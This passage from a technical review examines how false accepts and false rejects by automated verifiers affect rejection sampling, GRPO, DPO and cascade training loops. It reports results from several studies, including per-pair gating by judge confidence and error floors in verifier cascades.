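where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For η = 0.5, it is about 0.69 when N is 16 and 1.39 when N is 64. Larger changes of this kind can make training less stable, so extra samples may bring diminishing returns even with a strict filter.

### The same errors as a reward

In rejection sampling, a correct program that the filter rejects is missing from the data. In GRPO, such a program receives a reward of zero, and training makes it less likely if other programs for the same problem received a reward of one.

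Suppose the model writes eight correct programs for a problem. An accurate filter gives them all the same reward, so they produce no training signal. If the filter wrongly rejects two, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each accepted program a weight of +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. The model then learns to avoid two correct solutions to a problem it had already solved in every attempt. If the filter had a 25% chance of rejecting each correct program independently, about 90% of groups of eight correct programs would produce a false signal.

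Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 50 problems that it initially solved 25% to 75% of the time. They compared accurate tests with two kinds of error, each at a rate of 25%. The table shows averages over eight runs.

| Measure during training | Accurate filter | Accepts 25% of wrong programs | Rejects 25% of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no training signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
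| Size of the gradient | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| Programs that truly passed | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

False rejections changed the training signal more than false accepts did, which is the reverse of their ranking in rejection sampling. The two faulty filters have the same value of t − f, which determines the direction of learning in the theory of Rad and colleagues. However, the difference in how many programs truly passed is small compared with the variation between runs, and the experiment did not show which error does more harm on held-out problems.

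A larger study of GRPO did find a held-out benefit from removing false rejections. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks taken from GitHub. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject correct repairs, then wrote alternative repairs and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected a repair they considered reasonable.

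In one of these tasks, the model had to add a warning to pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The instructions did not specify the wording, but the hidden test required one exact sentence. All eight programs in a training group added a warning, and only the two that used that sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of their wording, so GRPO rewarded the model for matching a sentence it could not have inferred from the instructions.

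Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and compared it with one trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, two sets of held-out repair tasks. Part of the gain may have come from replacing tasks that the model could never pass with ones it could learn from.

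About a quarter of the repairs that passed the audited tests were wrong. Adding tests to catch some of them made no detectable difference to the held-out scores. This does not show that false accepts are harmless in GRPO, because the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs, and the held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong repairs.

### When strict tests discard good programs

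Zhou and colleagues found that requiring every test to pass worked best. The strict filter scored 0.98 points higher than even a filter that accepted any program passing at least half the tests. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, reached a different result with tests written by a model. They faced the same choice of what to accept, but their experiment was not a self-training loop, because they fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B on solutions written by stronger models.

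When a program had to pass every test, using two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by about 3 points, but adding a third or fourth lowered it. The additional tests removed hard problems more often than easy ones. In a separate comparison, Gureja and colleagues set the share of hard problems directly and accepted programs that passed at least 60% of their tests. Training on a set with 40% hard problems led to scores about 6 points higher than training on one with 20%, so losing hard problems can hurt the model more than accepting some faulty solutions to them.

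The best pass mark was usually between 60% and 80% when every setting used the same amount of training data. But a lower mark helped only when the tests were thorough. On LBPP, a difficult programming benchmark, lowering the mark from 100% to 70% reduced the score by half a point with the simplest tests, but raised it by one point with tests written to cover unusual inputs and neglected parts of the code.

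Human experts reviewed the simplest model-written tests for 300 Python programs and judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Of the programs these tests rejected, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. The junior programmers' tests could have missed some errors, but they agreed well with tests by senior colleagues. Failing a model-written test was therefore weak evidence that a program was wrong.

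Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues trained one model on solutions to 41,000 problems that had passed the tests and another on solutions to the same problems that had failed, and the first scored 3 points higher. This agrees with the result of Zhou and colleagues, who also kept the problems fixed when they changed precision. The studies' results differ when a stricter filter also changes the problems. Hiding correct programs evenly across problems did no measurable harm, but rejecting them mainly on hard problems removed the examples that helped most.

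## One verifier on two tasks: gains on MathVista, losses on MMMU

Zhou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the filter. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) kept the filter and the kind of loop the same and changed the task, using two sets of questions about images. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, the trained model improved on both the training questions and new ones. On MMMU, a set of college exam questions, it also improved on the training questions, but its accuracy on new questions fell slightly on average, a loss that the training scores alone would not have revealed. Lin, who did the work at Meta, revised the paper in September 2026, and summaries of the June version that still circulate describe other verifiers and larger drops.

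### The same loop on two benchmarks

The generators were three open vision-language models: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as filters and did not change during training. For each question, the generator wrote four answers. The filter scored each one from the question and the image, without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

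MMMU covers a wider range of subjects than MathVista. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,141 examples, drawn from 31 datasets, that require mathematical reasoning about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 college subjects, from art to engineering. About 94% are multiple-choice.

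On MathVista, Lin used 500 questions for training and held out 300. Qwen3-VL-4B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its filter, went from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions (+9.6 points) and from 65.0% to 73.0% on the held-out ones (+8.0 points). Most of the improvement carried over to new problems.

For MMMU, Lin split 900 questions into 700 for training and 200 held out, and tested every combination of generator and filter. Further runs used the answer key to order the pairs, which shows how the same loop performs with an oracle as its filter. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

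| Generator and filter | Training questions, filter's labels | Held-out, filter's labels | Training questions, correct labels | Held-out, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 3.1 | +3.8 | −0.8 | +11.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 2.5 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +6.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 3.1 | +4.7 | −2.3 | +6.5 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 2.5 | +5.5 | −1.7 | +7.2 | +1.8 |
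| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 3.1 | +4.3 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 2.5 | −1.2 | −4.9 | +5.8 | −2.0 |
| Average | +3.5 | −1.4 | +6.7 | +0.8 |

A gain on the training questions is weak evidence of skill, because DPO trained the model to favor particular answers to those questions. Even with correct labels, the average gain shrank from 6.7 points on the training questions to 0.8 on held-out ones. Poor transfer therefore explains most of the contrast with MathVista, and a perfect filter would have changed little. The filter's errors account for the rest, turning the 0.8-point gain on held-out questions into a 1.4-point loss.

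The 2.2-point difference is small compared with the noise. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over the six configurations reduces this noise less than averaging over six independent experiments would, because all six share the same held-out questions and there are only three starting models. Each configuration's held-out figure also comes from a single training run, and Lin repeated the training with other random seeds only for the 4B model.

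The 8B model's two correct-label runs give an idea of how much the results can vary. The answer key ordered the pairs in both runs, but one resulting model scored 55.6% on the held-out questions and the other 51.3%. More than half of the total drop in the table comes from the 8B model with Gemini 2.5, where correct labels also lowered accuracy. Without that configuration, the average drop is 0.7 points.

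The gain on MathVista is easier to distinguish from chance because it is about twice the standard error of the difference, even if the two scores are treated as independent. The safest reading is that the loop helped on MathVista, brought no measurable benefit on new MMMU questions, and may have done some harm there.

A replication on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had a similar result. Lin trained on 600 questions with images and held out 300. Scores rose 5.1 points on the training questions and fell 1.2 points on the held-out ones. This loss could also be due to chance, but it makes a pattern somewhat more likely.

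Lin's held-out comparison on MMMU also starts from low scores, 51.4% and 53.3%, while the original Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B score 70.7% and 72.9% in *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). The two evaluations probably used different questions and settings, but a difference of almost 20 points suggests that something in Lin's setup, such as the answer format, kept the models well below their best. If so, some of the changes in score may reflect how the models present their answers. Learning a format usually helps on new questions too, so this could more easily have inflated the MathVista gain than caused the MMMU loss.

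### Fidelity and transferability

To separate the filter's mistakes from poor transfer, Lin compares directions of training. A training step changes millions of weights at once, and the gradient gives the direction of that change. Three directions matter:

- g_V is the direction the filter's labels produce on the training questions.
- g_P is the direction correct labels would produce on the same questions.
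- g_Q is the direction correct labels would produce on the held-out questions.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lin defines

fidelity F = cos(g_V, g_P)

transferability T = cos(g_P, g_Q)

F falls when the filter mislabels pairs. T is low when learning the training questions does little to help the model answer new ones, and it does not depend on the filter's labels.

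For a developer, the important quantity is cos(g_V, g_Q), which indicates whether the filter's update helps on new questions. F and T do not determine it, but they set a lower limit. Let v, p and q be arrows of length 1 in the directions g_V, g_P and g_Q. Each of v and q has a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

v = F p + √(1 − F²) a

q = T p + √(1 − T²) b

Here a and b also have length 1, and both are at right angles to p. Multiplying the two expressions gives

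cos(g_V, g_Q) = FT + √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²) (a · b)

In the worst case, the sideways parts point in opposite directions and a · b is −1. Therefore

cos(g_V, g_Q) ≥ FT − √(1 − F²) √(1 − T²)

When F and T are positive, the right-hand side is positive exactly when F² + T² is greater than 1. This means the angles between g_V and g_P and between g_P and g_Q add up to less than 90 degrees. When this holds, a small enough step in the filter's direction is certain to reduce the DPO loss on correctly labeled held-out pairs.

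For the 4B model with Gemini 3.1 on MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, so FT is 0.593. The square roots √(1 − F²) and √(1 − T²) are 0.650 and 0.626, and their product is 0.407. The limit is 0.593 − 0.407, or about 0.19. The corresponding angles are 40.5 and 38.7 degrees, and their sum is 10.7 degrees below 90. Lin measured a cosine of 0.61, far above the limit.

On MMMU, Lin measured T in only one configuration, the 8B model with Gemini 2.5. F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, so the lower limit on the cosine is −0.76, which rules out almost nothing. The measured cosine was −0.13, so the filter's update pointed slightly away from the direction that would have helped on new questions, even though the correct update pointed slightly toward it.

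The size of this reversal suggests that the filter's errors were not random. If the sideways parts a and b were unrelated, a · b would be close to zero and the cosine would be close to FT. The measured cosine was 0.61 on MathVista, where FT is 0.59, but −0.13 on MMMU, where FT is 0.12, so the errors on MMMU must have pushed systematically against the held-out direction. The mismatch also grew during training, as F fell from 0.38 to 0.24 and the cosine fell from −0.13 to −0.22.

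However, gradients describe only small steps, and they did not predict accuracy in this configuration. T was positive, yet training on correct labels lowered held-out accuracy by 2.0 points. Lin therefore presents the margin as a conservative check, not a forecast of accuracy. The margin is of limited use during a real loop because calculating it requires correct answers to both the training and held-out questions, and a developer who has those answers can measure held-out accuracy directly.

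Lin did not test why T was so much lower on MMMU, but differences between the benchmarks may explain it. Lu, Bansal and colleagues built MathVista with up to 400 examples from each source dataset, and its 6,141 examples contain only 4,746 distinct questions. A held-out problem is therefore likely to resemble several training problems. The 700 MMMU training questions average about 23 per subject, and training on a question about a chest X-ray does little to help a model answer one about an electrical circuit.

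Many MMMU questions also require facts. Yue and colleagues examined 150 errors by GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, and attributed 29% of them to missing knowledge. Selecting among a model's own answers cannot supply that knowledge. Random guessing also scores 22% on the validation questions, so some answers labeled "correct" must be lucky guesses.

### Why precision did not separate the tasks

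The filter's precision was about the same on both benchmarks. In Lin's analysis of scored pairs, 52% of the preferred answers were correct on MathVista, and 52% were correct on MMMU for the 4B model with Gemini 3.1. But F was 0.76 on MathVista and 0.29 on MMMU. A developer who knew only the precision would have had no reason to expect different results.

Precision depends only on whether the preferred answer is correct, while DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. Two kinds of pair therefore lower precision equally but affect training differently. If the preferred answer is wrong and the rejected one is right, the pair trains the generator toward the error. If both are wrong, the pair trains it toward whatever else the filter rewards, such as a confident tone or a longer explanation.

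Pairs of two wrong answers are hard to avoid when the generator is weak. For the 4B model with Gemini 3.1, only 58% of MMMU questions had a correct answer among the four candidates. Even an oracle could not have chosen a correct answer for the other 42%. Gemini 3.1 chose a correct one for 41% of the questions, or 71% of those where it was possible. (This 41% covers a different pool of questions from the 52% above.)

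The more precise filter showed no benefit either. Gemini 3.1 chose correct answers more often than Gemini 2.5 for all three generators: 41% against 31% for the 4B model, 78% against 60% for the 7B model, and 46% against 35% for the 8B model. But for the 4B and 7B models, held-out accuracy ended slightly lower with Gemini 3.1. These differences are too small to show that precision is harmful, but they suggest that the steady relationship Zhou and colleagues found in rejection sampling on code may not hold for DPO in a domain where learning transfers poorly.

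### A reversed pair is a step backwards

Lin calls a pair reversed when the preferred answer is wrong and the rejected answer is right. The effect of such a pair follows from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived for the DPO loss. A pair pushes the model in the direction

u = β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes answer y more likely, and Δ measures how far training has already favored y⁺ over y⁻, relative to the reference copy. At the start of training, Δ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so

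u = (β/2) [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

Swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the bracket, so a reversed pair produces a step of the same size in the opposite direction. If every pair carried the same information and a share ρ were reversed at random, the average step would be 1 − 2ρ times the correct one. Reversing 10% of the pairs would leave 80% of the signal, and reversing 50% would leave none.

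Later in training, a reversed pair weighs more than a correct one. Once the model favors the right order by Δ, the ratio between the two steps is

(size of the reversed step) / (size of the correct step) = e^(βΔ)

With β = 0.1 (the value Lin used) and Δ = 10, the reversed step is 2.7 times as large. This could be one reason F declined during training on MMMU.

Reversed pairs alone probably do not explain the losses. On ScienceQA, 48% of the preferred answers were correct and 10.8% of the pairs were reversed, so both answers were wrong in about 41% of pairs. Correctly ordered pairs should have outnumbered reversed ones, unless most of the correct preferred answers were paired with another correct answer. Random reversals at this rate would weaken the update without reversing its direction. The pairs with two wrong answers are a more likely cause of the losses, though Lin did not measure their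 effect separately.

### Keeping pairs by confidence in the preferred answer

Lin's remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating (AAG), discards pairs whose preferred answer might be wrong. It keeps a pair only if the filter gave the preferred answer a high score (0.9 or more in the main experiments), regardless of the rejected answer's score. Alternatively, developers can keep a fixed share of pairs, starting with those whose preferred answers scored highest. Neither version needs correct labels.

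The argument for AAG is that if developers can keep only a certain number of pairs, keeping those whose preferred answers are most likely to be correct gives the highest precision. For this to work, answers with higher scores must be correct more often than answers with lower ones, but the filter's scores need not be accurate probabilities. A score of 0.9 may mean a 60% chance of being right.

A more common method keeps the pairs with the largest difference between the two scores. Suppose the filter scores one pair 0.95 and 0.80, and another 0.60 and 0.05. Selecting by difference keeps the second pair, whose preferred answer is doubtful, and may discard the first. The table shows the percentage of preferred answers that were correct on MMMU when Lin kept the same number of pairs with each method.

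| Share of pairs kept | 4B with Gemini 3.1, by confidence | 4B with Gemini 3.1, by difference | 8B with Gemini 2.5, by confidence | 8B with Gemini 2.5, by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| 80% | 63 | 51 | 64 | 53 |
| 60% | 81 | 49 | 77 | 50 |
| 40% | 87 | 47 | 78 | 40 |

Selecting by difference gave lower precision than no selection, possibly because of easy questions. If all four answers to a question are right, the filter is likely to give them all high scores, and selecting by difference then removes the pair because the scores are too close. AAG would keep the pair, but two correct answers provide no signal about correctness, so some of AAG's extra precision may come from pairs that are of little use for training.

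AAG also improved the gradients. On MMMU, it raised F from 0.29 to 0.42 for the 4B model with Gemini 3.1, and from 0.38 to 0.66 for the 8B model with Gemini 2.5. In the 8B case, the cosine with the held-out direction rose from −0.13 to +0.22. On ScienceQA, AAG halved the share of reversed pairs to 5.4%.

With AAG, held-out accuracy on MMMU rose by 1.0 points on average instead of falling by 1.4. AAG did better than the unselected pairs in all six configurations, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Lin reports a p-value of 0.031 for this result, the probability of six results in the same direction if each were a coin toss. The six comparisons share questions and starting models, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies. AAG reduced the largest loss, that of the 8B model with Gemini 2.5, from 4.9 points to 2.3.

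AAG's average gain was also slightly larger than the 0.8-point gain from correct labels. Better labels cannot explain the difference, so it came either from chance or from which questions remained in the training set. On the pairs AAG kept, ordering each pair by the answer key raised accuracy only from 54.0% to 54.8%.

It is less clear how strict the selection should be. For the 4B model with Gemini 3.1, accuracy on the training questions rose most, by 10.8 points, when Lin kept 60% of the pairs. Keeping only 20% raised precision to 92% but reduced the gain to 7.1 points, probably because it left only 46 of the 230 pairs in the training pool. However, these gains were measured on the training questions, and that measure failed to reveal the problem on MMMU. A high threshold may also remove mostly hard questions, which Gureja and colleagues found especially valuable in training on code.

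### Other evidence on selecting pairs

Experiments on chat support the emphasis on the preferred answer. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers graded by a separate reward model. Better preferred answers raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the grade difference within each pair stayed about the same. Widening that difference added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same.

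Their theory gives a reason. If the preferred and rejected answers come from distributions π₊ and π₋, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ [π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x)]^(1/β) × π₀(y|x)

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model π₀, the trained model equals π₊, the distribution of the preferred answers, so it also reproduces any errors in them.

Other researchers have had good results from selecting pairs with large score differences. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) makes the usual argument that a scoring mistake is less likely to reverse a pair when the scores are far apart. Training on 5,000 pairs that differed by at least three points led to a score of 83.2% on SysBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 80.9% for 5,000 pairs that differed by one point. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025)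 also select pairs with large differences, and they combine several reward estimates to reduce noise. They report an improvement of roughly 3% in iterative DPO with a quarter of the newly generated data.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), the model wrote 200 answers to each prompt. Training usually worked best when the preferred answer scored two standard deviations above the average and the rejected answer two below. This worked better than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairs with small score differences did poorly, but none of the pairings left the model worse than before DPO. Imperfect pairs therefore do not necessarily cause a loss like the one on MMMU.

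These results and Lin's can both be right, because a large difference can come from either answer. In Pan and colleagues' data, the sets with large differences also had better preferred answers. Training on those sets raised the win rate by 3.0 to 4.6 points, but most of that advantage disappeared once the preferred answers were identical. In Lin's data, preferred answers were wrong more often when the difference was large.

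Pan and colleagues also found a regression in one domain, which shrank but did not disappear when the preferred answers were better. They trained on prompts from Open Assistant, as Yuan and colleagues had done. They tested the model on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as word limits. The rejected answers were always the worst available.

| Preferred answers | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted (%) | IFEval (%) |
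|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Low quality | 15.2 | 66.5 |
| Medium quality | 17.0 | 70.4 |
| High quality | 17.4 | 70.2 |
| Best available | 20.9 | 72.3 |

Every run on the smaller collection improved chat but weakened the ability to follow precise instructions, as measured by IFEval. Raising the quality of the preferred answers cut the IFEval loss from 7.8 points to 2.0. With prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a collection about nine times as large, IFEval rose above its starting score even when the preferred answers were of low quality. The choice of training data therefore mattered as well as the selection of answers within each pair.

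## A loop whose own error reports stayed flat

Lin could see the losses on MMMU because the benchmark comes with correct answers. Developers without an answer key often use the filter itself to estimate how many errors remain. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju measured how wrong such an estimate can be. In their main training run, the estimated error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

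Rajput and colleagues built their loop on a cascade, a common way to cut the cost of running language models. A small, cheap model (the student) answers every question, and a second model (the verifier) accepts or rejects each answer. Users receive the accepted answers unchanged. A stronger, more expensive model (the teacher) writes a replacement for each rejected answer. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned the student on these replacements so that fewer would be needed in the next round.

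This student never trained on accepted answers, unlike a model in rejection sampling. When the verifier accepted a wrong answer, the user received it and the student got no correction.

### Hiding the answers from the verifier

For their oracle, Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, but showed the verifier only the problem and the student's solution. A program compared the student's final answer with the known one. It required an exact match on GSM8K and accepted any mathematically equivalent answer on the two hardest levels of MATH. These comparisons never affected what users received or what the student learned. The loop therefore ran as it would in a domain with no answer key, while the researchers could still count its mistakes.

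They also kept the measurement problems out of training and never changed the verifier's model, prompt or settings. In each round, they retrained the original student on all the corrections collected so far, to avoid the damage that repeated fine-tuning can do.

### False accepts by student and verifier size

The first measurements involved no training. The students were Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the verifier. On GSM8K, the verifier's false-accept rate rose from 0.12 for the 0.5B-parameter student (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) to 0.55 for the 14B student (0.44 to 0.66). The rates for the 7B, 14B and 32B students were too close to rank.

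Rajput and colleagues give the same explanation for the rise that Song and colleagues gave for larger generators, that the errors are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with 15 models. It compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the trend is not only due to strong models failing on harder problems. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to carry an early mistake through otherwise consistent reasoning.

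The trend also appears when the filter is a fixed set of software tests. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The error is easier to correct in filters that give a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared.

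The direction of the GSM8K result is therefore well supported, but its size is doubtful. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 95.9% accuracy on GSM8K for the 32B student, which would mean about 12 errors in 300 problems, but Rajput and colleagues counted 67. Different prompts could explain part of the difference, but exact matching may also have marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Each time the verifier approved such an answer, the measurement would have wrongly counted a false accept.

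This problem was probably smaller on MATH, where the program recognized equivalent answers. With the 7B student on 200 hard problems, the false-accept rate was 0.42 for GPT-4o mini but 0.05 to 0.09 for two stronger verifiers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. If the program had marked many correct answers wrong, the stronger verifiers would have accepted more of the answers it marked wrong.

The stronger verifiers made the cascade more expensive to run. GPT-4.1 rejected 92 of the 200 answers (46%), although only 78 (39%) were wrong. At a false-accept rate of 0.05, it caught about 74 of the errors and rejected about 18 of the 122 correct answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a better verifier cancels the saving that a cascade is meant to provide. But even a perfect verifier would have sent 39% of the questions to the teacher, so most of the teacher calls were due to the student's mistakes. With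 GPT-4.1 as the verifier, users would have received about 4 wrong answers from the student instead of 33.

### A flat estimate during a decline

The main training run used the 7B student, GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and GSM8K. In every round, the true error rate of the delivered answers was 5 to 11 times the verifier's estimate. In a control run without training, the true rate stayed near 13%. Training had therefore made the delivered answers worse, and the verifier's estimate did not reflect this.

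The error estimate stayed flat because of how the loop calculates it. The same verifier checks all the delivered answers a second time, and the estimate is the share it rejects. Because the verifier's settings never change and the system stores its verdicts, an answer it accepted once will pass again, whether right or wrong. Only the teacher's replacements can fail the second check. If the verifier sent 20% of the questions to the teacher and then rejected 15% of the replacements, the estimate would be 3%, no matter how many of the student's accepted answers were wrong.

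The run measures how many accepted errors such an estimate can miss. Proving that it misses them did not require a training run. The run used only one random seed, so another run might follow a different path, but the seed is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Rajput and colleagues go further and argue that nothing a developer can measure through the verifier would reveal the decline. The rejection rate may be an exception. If the false-accept rate had stayed constant while delivered errors more than doubled, the verifier would also have rejected more than twice as many wrong answers. A developer who expected rejections to fall would have noticed the increase. The increase would have stayed hidden only if the verifier had also begun to miss a larger share of the errors.

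### Why the student got worse

The loop weakened both the 1.5B and 7B students that Rajput and colleagues trained. Changing the teacher did not help, even when they used a larger model from the student's family. As the corrections accumulated, training eventually broke the student's output format, and the student's measured error rate rose toward 100%. Some of those errors may have been correct answers that the matching program could no longer parse.

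False accepts probably didn't directly cause this decline, because the accepted answers never entered the training set. They could only have kept useful corrections out of it. The composition of the training set is a more plausible explanation. It consisted mostly of hard questions the student had failed, with solutions in another model's style, and contained almost nothing the student already did well, so training on it could easily have caused forgetting.

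Rajput and colleagues compared the verifier with an oracle only in a simulation, so the language-model runs do not show what caused the decline.

### How the error floor arises

Rajput and colleagues also predict that if the loop did improve the student, the error rate of the delivered answers would level off above zero, at a value they call the error floor.

Let q be the student's error rate before training, and b the verifier's false-accept rate on its answers (f in the earlier formulas). The verifier catches a share 1 − b of the errors and misses the rest, so the student's answers contain

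detected errors = q(1 − b)

hidden errors = qb

If q = 0.40 and b = 0.30, the student gets 40 of every 100 questions wrong. The verifier catches 28 of these errors and misses 12. Under the simplifying assumptions that the verifier accepts every correct answer and the teacher is always right, users receive 12 wrong answers per 100 questions even before training starts.

Training supplies corrections only for the detected errors. Suppose each round removes half of them and has no effect on the hidden ones. The table shows the result per 100 questions.

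| Round | Student's errors | Rejected answers | Wrong answers delivered | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| 1 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 46% |
| 2 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 63% |
| 3 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 77% |
| Limit | 12 | 0 | 12 | 100% |

The student improves and the loop gets cheaper, but users receive as many wrong answers as before. The floor is

qb = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

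The false-accept rate rises because the detectable errors are disappearing, so a measurement made before the first round would badly understate the rate three rounds later.

In practice, learning from one mistake can help a student avoid others. Suppose that for each detected error training removes, it also removes γ hidden ones. Once all the detected errors are gone, the floor is

qb − γq(1 − b)

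With γ = 0.1, the floor in the example drops from 0.12 to 0.092. If γ is large enough, the formula gives no floor, so the prediction depends on how far the corrections generalize.

### Training on accepted answers too

Developers could also add the student's accepted answers to the training set. This might prevent the kind of collapse Rajput and colleagues saw, because most of those answers are correct and all are in the student's own format. But in the example, 12 of the first 72 accepted answers are wrong, and the student would learn to repeat them.

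Rajput and colleagues model this by letting the hidden errors grow by a fraction α each round. If α is 0.1 and nothing offsets the growth, the 12 hidden errors per 100 questions become about 16 after three rounds. Errors cannot grow at that rate forever, so the model describes only a limited number of rounds.

They tested both versions of the loop in a simulation where a simple classifier sorted random inputs into ten classes. The verifier approved every answer in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs. Elsewhere, it accepted only answers that matched its own. The table shows error rates (%) after eight rounds, averaged over 20 random seeds.

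| Verifier and training data | Student's errors | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect verifier, no training | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| Imperfect verifier, corrections and accepted answers | 35.6 | 29.6 |
| Imperfect verifier, corrections only | 30.4 | 24.9 |
| Perfect verifier, corrections only | 28.3 | 0 |

Delivered errors leveled off well above zero, while the verifier's estimate stayed below 5%. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that an error floor was almost inevitable, because the simulated loop never trains on corrections from the region where the verifier approves everything. The result shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't show that language models have a floor of this size.

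With an initial error rate of 43.8% and a false-accept rate of 76.4%, the predicted error floor was 33.4%. Both trained students ended below it because corrections in one region also helped in the other. Adding the accepted answers undid part of that improvement, leaving the floor about five points higher than it was without them.

The verifier's misses had surprisingly little effect on the student's own skill. A student trained on corrections from the imperfect verifier had an error rate 2.1 points higher than one trained with a perfect verifier. Adding the accepted answers to the training data raised the error rate by another 5.2 points. In this simulation, learning from wrong answers did more harm than missing the chance to correct them. Code experiments by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues suggested the same.

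Delivered errors fell from 25% to 14% when four verifiers with different blind regions checked the answers and any one of them could reject an answer. Auditing a random 40% of the answers lowered errors only to 22%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much shared blind spots limit a group of verifiers. If 60% of a generator's answers are correct and a tenth of the wrong ones get past every available verifier, at most 94% of the accepted answers can be correct, however many checks developers add.

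### The limit on resampling

False accepts also limit systems that involve no training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The models' accuracy cannot exceed the tests' precision, the same ceiling as in Iyengar's work. If a stronger model's first-try accuracy is above that ceiling, a weaker model cannot match it by sampling more.

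The same hidden errors produce this limit and the floor in the training loop. With q = 0.40 and b = 0.30, the verifier accepts 60 correct answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 100. If all the questions were equally hard, resampling would leave 12/72 of the answers wrong, or about 17%. Only 12% of the cascade's answers are wrong because the teacher answers the other 28 questions correctly. Stroebl and colleagues' limit applies to a fixed generator, whereas Rajput and colleagues predict that the hidden errors will persist even as the generator improves.

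As in mathematics, answers that pass only after several failed attempts are less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. With more failures before a pass, the chance that the passing program is correct approaches 37%.

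Additional attempts can therefore do more harm than good. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Small trials may not show where accuracy will level off. Dorner et al. (*ROC-N-Reroll*, 2026) proved that it is generally impossible to predict the accuracy of heavy resampling from results with few samples.

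Stroebl and colleagues also found that the accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often. This is compatible with a false-accept rate that rises with the student's ability, because that rate is a share of wrong answers, while their finding is about a share of accepted answers. Suppose a filter accepts every correct answer. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the filter accepts 5% of its errors, 31% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the filter accepts 30% of its errors, only 3% are wrong.

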